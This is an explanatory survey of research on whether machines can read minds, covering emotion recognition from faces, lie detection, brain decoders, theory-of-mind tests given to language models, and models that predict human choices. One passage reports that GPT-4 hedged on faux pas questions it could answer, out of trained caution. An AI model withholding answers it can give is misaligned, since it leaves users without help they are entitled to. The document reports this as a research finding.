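People seem better at reading faces than they are, partly because of how researchers test them. In a typical experiment, people choose which of six emotion words fits a photograph, so they cannot answer "puzzled" or "in pain". When people use their own words, they agree less. The wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear looks threatening to Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea.

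Software is also less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* tested several systems on four collections of facial expressions. Average accuracy was about 74% on the two most controlled collections and about 36% on the hardest. The general-purpose models recognised happiness best and often missed fear, disgust and anger almost completely.

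### Signals that people cannot see

*Beyond Valence and Arousal* (Simhon, Meiran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a machine can read more from a face than people can. The researchers showed 110 Israeli students 150 short videos chosen to cause disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. Ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras recorded the students' faces, including changes in temperature and blood flow. The researchers trained a program on 109 students, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every student. Ten members of the laboratory also watched a sample of the face videos and guessed the category. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

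| Kind of video | Program | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual desire | 59.5% | 17.3% |
| Neutral | 44.2% | 44.3% |
| Disgust | 40.9% | 44.3% |
| Fear | 39.8% | 19.1% |
| Amusement | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The program did better than the judges only on fear and sexual desire, where the judges did no better than chance. Simhon and colleagues think it probably relied on physical changes that people can't easily see. If so, its advantage came from better sensors rather than faster processing.

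The setting strongly favoured the program because the students kept their heads on a chin rest and watched five videos of the same kind in a row. The test also used new students but not new videos, so the program had already learned from other students' reactions to the same clips. Some of its success may therefore reflect the particular clips rather than the emotions they caused.

General-purpose models have recognised emotions from voices and gestures about as well as people, or worse. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) tested three older versions of Google's Gemini on acted recordings. The best version identified 47.1% of the emotions in voices, compared with 45.2% for people, a difference that could be chance. On gestures it scored 71.4% and people scored 77.1%. It was better than people at recognising positive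 gestures but much worse on negative ones (58.8% against 77.0%), and no version ever recognised "hurt".

### Judging character from a face

People also judge character from faces, and they tend to agree about who looks competent or trustworthy. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji found in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) that language models make the same judgements. In 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials, they showed four models pairs of faces and asked questions such as which person was more competent. Most of the faces were computer-generated, and earlier research had established which face in a pair people would tend to choose.

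When asked which face was more competent, GPT-4o chose the expected one 88% of the time, the newer GPT-5 94%, Gemini 3 Flash Preview 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 89%. GPT-5 recommended the more competent-looking face 97% of the time in decisions such as whom to hire as a university president or trust with a retirement portfolio. GPT-4o chose the less trustworthy-looking face as the more likely serial killer, human trafficker or fraudster in 69% of trials. The researchers told the models to rely on instinct when uncertain, so the models may be more cautious in ordinary use.

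These percentages show only how closely the models match human opinion. They don't measure accuracy, because the faces are computer-generated and belong to no real person, so there is no correct answer about who is competent. Lehr and colleagues say that human judgements of this kind have little or no basis in reality.

The models have learned how observers will react to a face, though. Since these impressions influence votes and criminal sentences, a campaign could use a model to guess which candidate will look competent to voters in a photograph. The model would be inferring the voters' beliefs rather than the candidate's character.

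### The European ban

The EU's AI Act forbids using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and also covers selling systems for that purpose. A call centre may not use software that monitors employees' voices for signs of boredom, and a school may not use cameras to monitor pupils' moods. The Act does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that warns a tired pilot. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it does not cover a program that checks the wording of employees' emails for anger.

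The Act gives two main reasons. The first is that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and does not generalise well, which are the same criticisms that Barrett and colleagues make of the common view. The second is that these systems are intrusive and could lead to unfair treatment where one side has much more power, as when an employee can't easily refuse to be filmed by her boss. Better technology would weaken the first reason but probably strengthen the second, because accurate monitoring would be more intrusive.

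### Lies

People are poor at detecting lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) gives their average accuracy as about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, and describes a tendency to assume that others are telling the truth. AI does better in some tests. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AI was nearly 80% accurate on statements from real trials, but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

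The result from trials is harder to interpret than one from an experiment, where researchers can tell half the participants to lie. In a trial, researchers can't choose who lies and often have to infer it from the verdict or other evidence. If the liars are mostly defendants and the truth-tellers mostly witnesses, a program can score well by learning to distinguish defendants from witnesses.

A better test of a lie-detection program uses a different kind of lie from those it was trained on. *DeceptionX* (2026) describes a system that analyses several kinds of evidence together. Trained on two collections of lies and tested on a third, the system averaged 57% accuracy, about three percentage points above the best earlier system. Human accuracy is usually close to this, but it was measured on different material.

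*Semantics of Subterfuge* (Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb, 2026) compared six specially trained models and seven language models on seven collections of text, and also found that performance depended heavily on the kind of material. The language models often did worse when asked to reason step by step than when asked for an immediate answer. The extra reasoning did not make up for weak evidence, just as it did not for the people whom Eyal and colleagues told to think harder.

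*Domain-independent deception* argues that different kinds of deception share some linguistic cues, and reports that one model trained on five collections did well on several of them. Shared cues would help a program detect a new kind of lie, but this result doesn't test that, because the model had already trained on the kinds of deception it was tested on, such as job scams.

A few liars in a crowd are even harder to pick out than the rare attributes in the Facebook research. If 10 of 1,000 airport passengers are lying, a program that correctly classifies 57% of liars and 57% of truth-tellers will flag about 6 liars and 426 honest passengers.

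### How a brain decoder works

A brain decoder uses recordings of brain activity to estimate what someone is hearing, seeing or thinking. Pasley, David and colleagues reconstructed the sounds of speech from electrodes in the brains of neurosurgical patients who were listening to it (*Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, 2012). Tang and colleagues recovered some of the meaning without surgery by using functional MRI (fMRI), in which a large scanner measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity (*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, 2023).

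Their method had five steps:

1. A participant listens to stories in the scanner for 16 hours.
2. A language model turns the words of the stories into numbers that represent their meaning. From these, the researchers build a model that predicts how this participant's brain will respond to any given words.
3. The participant hears a new story, and a language model suggests several ways it might begin.
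4. The program predicts the brain response to each suggestion and compares it with the actual recording.
5. The program keeps the suggestions that fit best, extends each of them with more words, and repeats the comparison.

This is Bayes' rule again, with words in place of goals and beliefs:

$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{recording}) \propto P(\text{recording} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$$

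The brain model supplies the likelihood, and the language model supplies the prior. The decoder relies heavily on the prior because the recording is slow. Blood oxygen takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, and in that time a listener may hear more than 20 words. The decoder therefore recovers the gist much better than the wording. When one participant heard a speaker say that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." The decoder's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, was above 90%.

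A strong prior can also mislead, because a language model can write a plausible sentence without any information from the brain. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's output with what it would produce without a useful recording. *Brain-CLIPLM* includes such comparisons. It uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and argues that recovering keywords from EEG is more realistic than recovering whole sentences. A language model then builds a sentence around the keywords.

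Tang and colleagues also tested whether their decoder needed the participant's cooperation. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance on a new person. Participants could also defeat a decoder trained on their own scans by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

### Decoders since 2025

In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth adapted existing decoders to new people with about an hour of scanning, rather than the 16 hours of training needed before. The new participants could watch silent films instead of listening to stories. The researchers matched each person's responses with those of earlier participants, so the decoder did not have to be trained from scratch. But each new person had to lie still and pay attention for that hour.

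In *Mind captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa generated written descriptions of videos from the brain activity of people watching or remembering them. Six people watched more than 2,000 short videos in an fMRI scanner, and he trained a separate decoder for each person. The decoder estimated a scene's meaning from the scan, then repeatedly changed the words of a description until its meaning matched the estimate. The descriptions identified the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When people remembered a video instead of watching it, the best results were close to 40%, though the participants were deliberately recalling the video as instructed.

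Other researchers have tried faster recording methods. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and like EEG it can follow changes within a fraction of a second. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, analysed recordings from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words. Their program could decode some words absent from its training data. It did better with MEG than with EEG, and better when people read than when they listened. It kept improving with more training data.

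Typing gives better results. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong with MEG (19% for the best participants) and 67% with EEG. Many errors were letters close to the right one on the keyboard, which suggests that the decoder was partly reading finger movements. It would reveal much less about someone who thought of a sentence without intending to type it.

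The most accurate decoding of inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, requires brain surgery. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) reports on four people with severe paralysis who had tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. When they imagined saying sentences, the word error rate was 14–33% with a vocabulary of 50 words and 26–54% with one of 125,000 words. The participants wanted the decoder to succeed because it might give them an easier way to communicate.

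Kunz and colleagues could also detect some of the numbers when participants counted shapes on a screen, though they had not asked them to use inner speech. An implant that helps someone speak might therefore reveal words she meant to keep to herself. To prevent this, the researchers tested training the decoder to ignore inner speech. They also tested keeping it off until the user imagined a password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

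### Someone who does not cooperate

For now, brain decoding is almost useless against an unwilling opponent. A poker player won't agree to brain surgery or spend an hour in a scanner to help a rival train a decoder. If forced into the scanner, she could disrupt the decoding by moving her head or thinking about animals. Even a perfect transcript of her inner speech might not reveal what she will do, because people silently rehearse plans they later abandon.

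Cameras and microphones are more practical than brain recordings because an opponent can use them without the player's help, but what they record is easier to fake. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people who weren't happy deliberately produced the smile that is supposed to show genuine happiness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes a theory that liars watch their audience and adjust their behaviour, which makes any fixed set of cues less reliable. If half of 100 statements were lies, a lie detector with 57% accuracy would classify about 57 correctly, seven more than a coin toss. That could still be valuable to someone who plays thousands of hands, as long as the other players don't change their behaviour once they know about the detector.

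Changes in temperature and blood flow are the most plausible exception, since people can't see them and may find them hard to control. Simhon and colleagues' results make this worth taking seriously, but their students sat still and had no reason to hide what they felt. A more relevant test would involve filming people who can move freely and who earn money if they keep the program from guessing correctly.

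## Theory-of-mind tests given to language models and people

Theory-of-mind tests ask what fictional characters believe and feel. Because the test writer decides this, researchers don't have to find out what anyone felt, as they do when they film or scan real people. Psychologists developed the tests for children and adults, and researchers now give the same kinds of questions to language models.

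### The false-belief task

The story about Vicki's violin is a false-belief task. The best-known version involves two girls called Sally and Anne, and goes roughly like this:

> Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will she look for it?

The correct answer is the basket, for the same reason that Vicki will look in the blue container: she didn't see the move. Children usually start to get such questions right at about age four.

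A correct answer shows that the test-taker can separate what Sally knows from what they know themselves, but not how they did it. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, cite the requirements that the character's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own and that no simpler process should be enough to produce the right answer. Sally's story meets the first requirement but probably not the second. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that a test-taker only needs to have noticed that people tend to look for things where they last saw them.

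Careful researchers add a control story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer becomes the box. This detects a program that always names the original hiding place, but not one that names the place where Sally last saw the marble, because that rule gives the right answer to both stories.

### The models of 2023

Michal Kosinski, who had worked on the Facebook studies, reported in 2023 that language models could pass false-belief tasks, and published the work in 2024. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

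Tomer Ullman then showed that a model that passes such tasks can fail slightly altered versions. In another classic task, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman's alterations removed the character's false belief, for example by making the bag out of clear plastic so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks, but in many cases it answered the altered ones as if the character were still mistaken. This suggests that it had learned to associate a wrong label with a mistaken character, without taking account of what the character could see.

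In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan, Cristina Becchio and other researchers used a wider range of tests to compare several language models with 1,907 people. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" about lies, manipulation and misunderstandings. Understanding a hint means, for instance, realising that a friend who says it's hot in here wants you to open the window.

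According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, GPT-4 matched people on tests of false beliefs and beat them on irony, hints and strange stories, but did worse on faux pas, in which one character offends another without meaning to. Meta's Llama 2 also matched people on false beliefs, but it beat them on faux pas and did worse on everything else.

The faux pas scores of GPT-4 and Llama 2 were both misleading. The researchers asked GPT-4 follow-up questions and concluded that it could identify the right answer but was too cautious to commit to it, probably because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported claims. Llama 2 did well because the test always asked some version of "Did Alice know that she was insulting Bob?" and the correct answer was always no, so a model could get a perfect score by answering "no" every time.

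### Altered and newly written stories since 2025

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 language models that anyone can download. They used 192 versions of 12 stories from a 2023 study, which had also tested people. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box and somebody moves it to a basket, in front of John or while he is away. The passage ends mid-sentence, for example with "John believes the book is in the", and the researchers check whether the model gives "box" or "basket" the higher probability. A model whose answers didn't depend on whether John saw the move would be right half the time.

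The 41 models averaged 56.4% and the best scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Only 14 models reliably changed their predictions depending on whether John had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). The largest models in the main comparison had about 32 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, so these scores are weak evidence of how the most capable systems would perform.

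About one adult in six failed a task that most five-year-olds can do, probably because the adults weren't paying much attention. Natalie Shapira, a critic of both Kosinski's study and the 2024 comparison, told IEEE Spectrum that paid online participants don't always do their best.

De Haan and colleagues tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude that write out their reasoning before answering. Ullman's altered stories had been public for years and could have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote a new story for each kind of change he had made. They found that reasoning models coped consistently better with altered stories and reworded questions. They think these models more reliably find answers that earlier models sometimes found, rather than reasoning about minds in a new way.

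Ullman's criticism is therefore much weaker against recent models than against GPT-3.5, though it may still apply to some of them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 papers, by Rocca and colleagues and by Rooy, as further evidence that models give inconsistent answers when the stories change slightly.

### Beliefs about beliefs

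Contests often call for higher-order theory of mind, which the simple false-belief task doesn't test. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories of about 200 words each about situations such as love affairs and rivalry at work. Test-takers judged whether statements about each story were true or false. Some statements were about plain facts, and others took the form "Anna thinks that Ben wants Carla to believe...".

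Street and colleagues count the thinker's own mental state as one order, so they call "I think you believe" second-order. If "he knows that I am bluffing" were counted as first-order, each of their orders would be one lower. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and the two best models.

| Order, as Street and colleagues count | Mental states attributed to others | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | People |
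|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 2 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 3 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 4 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| 6 | 5 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | | 89 | 84 | 90 |

According to the paper's summary, GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers presented 14 statements at each order in four ways, which makes 56 answers per order. At the sixth order, GPT-4 got 52 right and people got 46. People's lead at the fifth order, however, was statistically significant.

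The small number of statements may also explain why people did so much better at the fifth order than the fourth, because the fourth-order statements may have happened to be harder. Street and colleagues checked those statements for anything unusual and found nothing. They suggest that a different mental process takes over at the fifth order.

However, the human score is the majority's, which can be higher than a typical person's. More than 29,000 people each judged one statement, and the researchers used the majority's answer. If 70% of people judge each of ten statements correctly, the majority scores 100%, even though the average person would score 70%. GPT-4 roughly matched the majority, so it probably did better than most individuals. It was also an early version, tested in January 2024.

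### Emotional intelligence

Models have a clearer lead on tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81% across the five tests, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

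| What the test-taker must choose | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective action for somebody who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| The emotion that a situation would cause, or the reverse | 78% | 60% |
| The two emotions that a longer description conveys | 85% | 67% |
| The most helpful thoughts when you are upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| The best response to somebody else's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

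The people in the original studies were mostly students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62%. This narrows the gap between people and the models, but most of it remains.

The meaning of the gap depends on who decided the right answers. A panel of experts chose some of them, and others came from psychological theories about which situations cause which emotions, or when it is better to compromise than to compete. A high score therefore shows that the models know what psychologists recommend, and they have presumably read far more psychology than the average student. This knowledge is more useful for comforting a colleague than for predicting what the colleague will do, because people often don't do what psychologists recommend.

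### The mind in the eyes

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) used the standard test and a version with faces of several races. GPT-4o did better than people when the faces were upright and worse than people when they were upside down.

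The model tended to misread a face in the same way each time. Its pattern of errors was similar to people's for upright faces but different in kind for inverted ones. This difference matters more than the lower score, since inverted faces are rare in practice. It shows that a model and a person can get similar results on ordinary photographs while processing them differently, which becomes obvious only when the images are unusual. Consistent errors are also harder to remove, because asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer would repeat the mistake.

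### Using a belief to change what someone does

A language model may correctly infer what someone believes but fail to use that inference. For example, it might answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour, then predict that she will put the carton back on the shelf. Gu and colleagues designed the SimpleToM test (2024) to expose this gap. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that language models did poorly at making unprompted inferences about mental states when planning what to do.

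Moore and colleagues cite both of these and go further, with a game in which the player has to change someone's mind. A "persuader" chats with a "target", who will choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader can withhold facts but can't lie.

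In this invented example, the proposals are about AI policy, and the target likes safety, speed of development and public trust equally. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. An increase is shown as +1 and a decrease as −1.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's total at first | After two well-chosen facts | After all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
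| B | 0 | +1 (unknown to target) | +1 (unknown to target) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown to target) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers option C. If the persuader reveals that A increases speed and C reduces safety, the target switches to A. But if the persuader reveals all the facts, the target chooses B. To win reliably, the persuader must know what the target likes and which facts the target already has.

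The target was a simple program that always chose the proposal with the highest total. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences honestly but never volunteered anything. In half of the games, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences and only had to predict which facts would change its choice. In the other half, the persuader had to find them out by asking. Moore and colleagues tested 124 people and OpenAI's o1-preview, then repeated the experiment with a later OpenAI model, o3, in the 2026 study.

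| Persuader | Success with the target's mind shown | Success with the target's mind hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | significantly lower than people |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

When o3 had to discover what the target knew and wanted, it did no better than revealing six facts at random, which would succeed about 7.5% of the time. The models' main failing was asking too few questions. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people, who asked more about the target first. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 29% after eight, but the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

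Moore and colleagues may go too far in concluding that people understand how beliefs and desires cause choices, while the models rely on learned associations. In a small trial of 20 games, the researchers made o1-preview choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, and it won 80% of them. It could evidently use the answers once it had them, but a hint that it might want to ask questions was not enough.

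The human results are also puzzling if people succeed by reasoning about the target's mental state, because they did no better when they could see it than when they couldn't. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't fully understand the instructions. In the 2026 paper, they acknowledge that limits on planning or memory, or the target's unhelpfulness, could also explain the models' failure. When real people played the target, o3 was at least as successful as human persuaders. It still asked very few questions, but people sometimes say what they want to know without being asked.

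Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking people what they think. But calculating faster doesn't replace asking, which was also true for the couples Eyal and colleagues studied.

### What the tests measure

Critics of these tests make three main complaints. The simplest is contamination, meaning that a model may just remember a story and its answer from its training data. This is probably not the main explanation for the recent results. Street and colleagues wrote new stories for their test, and de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones for each of Ullman's changes. In the research on emotional intelligence, the questions about helpful thoughts at work are protected by copyright, so they are less likely to appear in training data. The models' lead on those questions was still 30 percentage points, as large as on any other test.

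Shortcuts are harder to rule out, because new stories can contain the same patterns as old ones. Street and colleagues found one in GPT-3.5, which answered "true" 44% of the time when the question read "true or false", but only 23% of the time when it read "false or true". The order did not affect GPT-4's answers.

People also use shortcuts. Trott and colleagues found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the passage says "John thinks the book is in the" than when it says "John looks for the book in the". This makes sense, because we tend to say someone "thinks" something when we suspect they are wrong. The effect was about as large in people as in the models, so people may also have learned it from patterns in language.

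The third complaint is that psychologists designed the tests for humans, and often for children. When a four-year-old says that Sally will look in the basket, a psychologist can infer much more about the child, because other children who pass the test are similar to her in many ways. A language model lacks this similarity, so passing the test doesn't support the same inference. Even among people, the inference sometimes fails. Street and colleagues note that autistic people often pass structured tests but find it hard to apply the same reasoning spontaneously.

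Others think successful prediction is all that theory of mind requires. De Haan and colleagues follow Alan Turing in treating acting as if one had the ability as equivalent to having it. Street and colleagues are more cautious, but they also say we shouldn't deny that a model has an ability just because it works differently from a human brain, as long as its method is general and reliable. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, leave open whether good performance is enough or whether a system's theory of mind must also resemble the biological kind.

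For someone who worries about being outwitted, the second view is largely right. A poker player loses the same amount of money whether the machine understands her or has only learned which bets tend to follow which cards. The critics' objections still matter, because a machine that relies on shortcuts will fail when the shortcuts stop working. In practice, it matters how wide a range of situations the machine can handle. At the same workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests and stressed the ability to generalise about a person from one context to another. None of the tests above measures that ability, because each character appears in only one story.

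### Right answers and real people

A test with an answer key leaves out much of what makes real people hard to predict. Its stories contain the relevant facts and little else. Readers know exactly what Sally saw, that she wants the marble, and that nobody has told her Anne moved it to the box. A real Sally might look in the box first because Anne has played this trick before. An observer who didn't know that would predict wrongly, even with perfect reasoning about beliefs.

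The answer key also gives the same answer for everyone. The correct answer for Alfonso is relief, since most people would be glad to see an unpleasant supervisor leave. But suppose that, of 100 real employees in his position, 70 said they were relieved and 30 said they were mainly sad, perhaps because the supervisor also protected their jobs. A model with a perfect test score would predict relief for all 100 and be right about 70, which only matches the baseline. To do better, the model would need to know something about each employee, and the researchers would need to check its predictions against what the employees said they felt instead of against the key.

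## Predicting choices in laboratory experiments

In a choice experiment, researchers can check a prediction against what a person does, so they don't need an answer key. They might offer people either £40 for certain or a 50% chance of £100, and record which each person takes. They can put the same offer to hundreds of people and vary the amounts thousands of times, which gives a program plenty of examples to learn from.

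### How a choice model works

A choice model takes a description of the options and gives the probability that someone will pick each one. The simplest starting point is expected value, the average amount an option pays. The risky option above has an expected value of 0.5 × £100 = £50, so anyone who cared only about average winnings would prefer it to £40. But suppose 60 out of 100 people take the £40.

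Expected utility theory can explain this by assuming that each extra pound matters less than the one before. If the value of an amount is its square root, the sure option is worth √40 ≈ 6.3 and the risky one is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. A further formula turns the difference in value, V, into a probability:

$$P(\text{sure}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,[V(\text{sure}) - V(\text{risky})]}}$$

The number η (eta) works like β in the model of the simulated walkers. The larger η is, the more consistently people choose the option they value more. With η = 0.5, the model predicts that 66% of people will take the £40.

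The true figure is 60%, so the error is 6 percentage points. Lowering η to 0.3 would bring this prediction down to 60%, but it would also change the prediction for every other offer. Training therefore means searching for the settings that give the lowest average squared error over all the offers in the training data. Researchers then test the model on offers that were not in the training data.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) treats outcomes as gains or losses, gives losses more weight than equal gains, and replaces each probability with a subjective weight. If people treat a 50% chance as 45%, the risky option's value falls from 5 to 4.5, which makes the £40 even more attractive.

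### Ten thousand gambles

Before 2021, the largest collection of such problems had fewer than 300, too few for a neural network to learn much. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 problems for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They trained their models on about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest.

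The researchers first kept the structure of the old theories and let a network learn the details. For expected utility, for example, the network could learn any curve relating money to value. They then removed assumptions one at a time until the network could use all the information about both gambles in any way that improved its predictions. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which option most people would choose.

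| Model | What it allows | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Subjective values for money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Subjective values and subjective probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | A blend of two value curves and two probability curves that depends on the problem | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything | 84.81% |

The unrestricted network got about 25 more problems right per 1,000 than prospect theory did. Its lead looked larger on squared error, which also depends on how accurately a model predicts the size of the majority, such as whether it is 55% or 95%.

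Its main advantage was that it could account for context. In the older theories, a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. Peterson and colleagues found that how people value one gamble depends on the other, especially on the other's possible payoffs. The mixture of theories captured most of this effect in a form that researchers can understand. When one gamble was better in every outcome, it assumed a fixed chance that people would still choose the worse one.

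Theories designed by people tended to predict choices better than the networks did when there were as few problems as earlier researchers had. The networks did better only when there were thousands of problems. Similarly, the program that used Facebook likes needed enough of them to become more accurate than a spouse.

These percentages measure how often a model predicts the majority's choice, so predicting "sure" in the running example counts as correct even though 40 of the 100 people chose the gamble. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted their mixture model to individual participants. Its average squared error on new choices was 0.058, about 8% lower than prospect theory's 0.063.

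### How complete is a theory?

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed measuring how much of the achievable improvement over a baseline a model delivers:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

The naive error is the baseline's, for example that of tossing a coin. The best achievable error is that of the best possible rule using the same information. Here are three invented problems, each put to 100 people:

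| Sure option | Risky option | People who choose the sure option | Wrong predictions by expected value | Wrong predictions by expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 50% chance of £100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| £20 | 50% chance of £100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| £45 | 50% chance of £60 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

A coin toss is wrong half the time. The best rule predicts the majority's choice each time and is wrong in 60 cases out of 300, or 20%. Expected value is wrong in 80 cases, or 26.7%, so its completeness is (50 − 26.7) / (50 − 20), or about 78%. Expected utility with the square-root curve matches the best rule's 60 errors, so its completeness is 100%, even though it mispredicts one choice in five.

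The score also depends on the information researchers consider. Suppose that knowing each person's savings would let the best rule cut its errors to 12%. Expected utility's predictions would stay the same, but its completeness would fall to (50 − 20) / (50 − 12), or 79%. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that changing the information or the set of gambles changes the result. Even when the score is high, learning more about the person could therefore improve predictions a lot.

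A model can also score highly because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends measuring "restrictiveness" alongside completeness. Researchers measure restrictiveness by checking how well a model can fit artificial data, according to *Theory as data compression* (2026). If the model fits made-up choices as well as real ones, researchers learn little about human behaviour from its success with the real ones.

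The original measure scores a theory by its best-fitting version, which researchers can identify only after seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a newer measure, "probabilistic completeness", which includes all the versions a theory allows, weighted by their probability. This lowers the score of a theory that fits well with one value of η but badly with most others. It is also closer to the position of someone who has to make a prediction before anyone has chosen.

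### Centaur

Models of gambles don't predict how people memorise a list or learn which fruit machine pays best. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, an attempt at one model for all such tasks.

Psych-101 is a collection of 160 psychology experiments converted into text. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The tasks involve gambling, memory, learning and planning. Each record covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and each response.

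The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the responses. They left its 70 billion parameters alone and added small "adapters" to its layers. In simplified form, a layer normally multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers, W. With an adapter, the output becomes

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

L₁ and L₂ are much smaller tables, and α sets how much weight they get. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. An adapter of the size Binz and colleagues used would have one table of 8,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 8,000, or 128,000 numbers. Across the whole model, the adapters increased the number of parameters by only 0.15%. Training counted only errors in predicting human responses, so Centaur was not trained to predict the wording of the instructions. It took about five days on a single processor.

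To test Centaur on new people, the researchers trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and kept the other 10% for testing. They also tried it on experiments outside Psych-101:

- **A new cover story.** Psych-101 includes a task in which people choose spaceships to search for treasure. The test used a version with magic carpets.
- **A new structure.** Psych-101 includes tasks in which people repeatedly choose between two options and learn how much each pays. The test had three options.
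- **A new domain.** The researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101, then tested Centaur on questions based on a law school entrance exam.

The paper scores each model by the probability it gave to the response the person actually made, and reports the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better models. The table converts these averages into typical probabilities (for example, 0.44 becomes e^−0.44 ≈ 64%).

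| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

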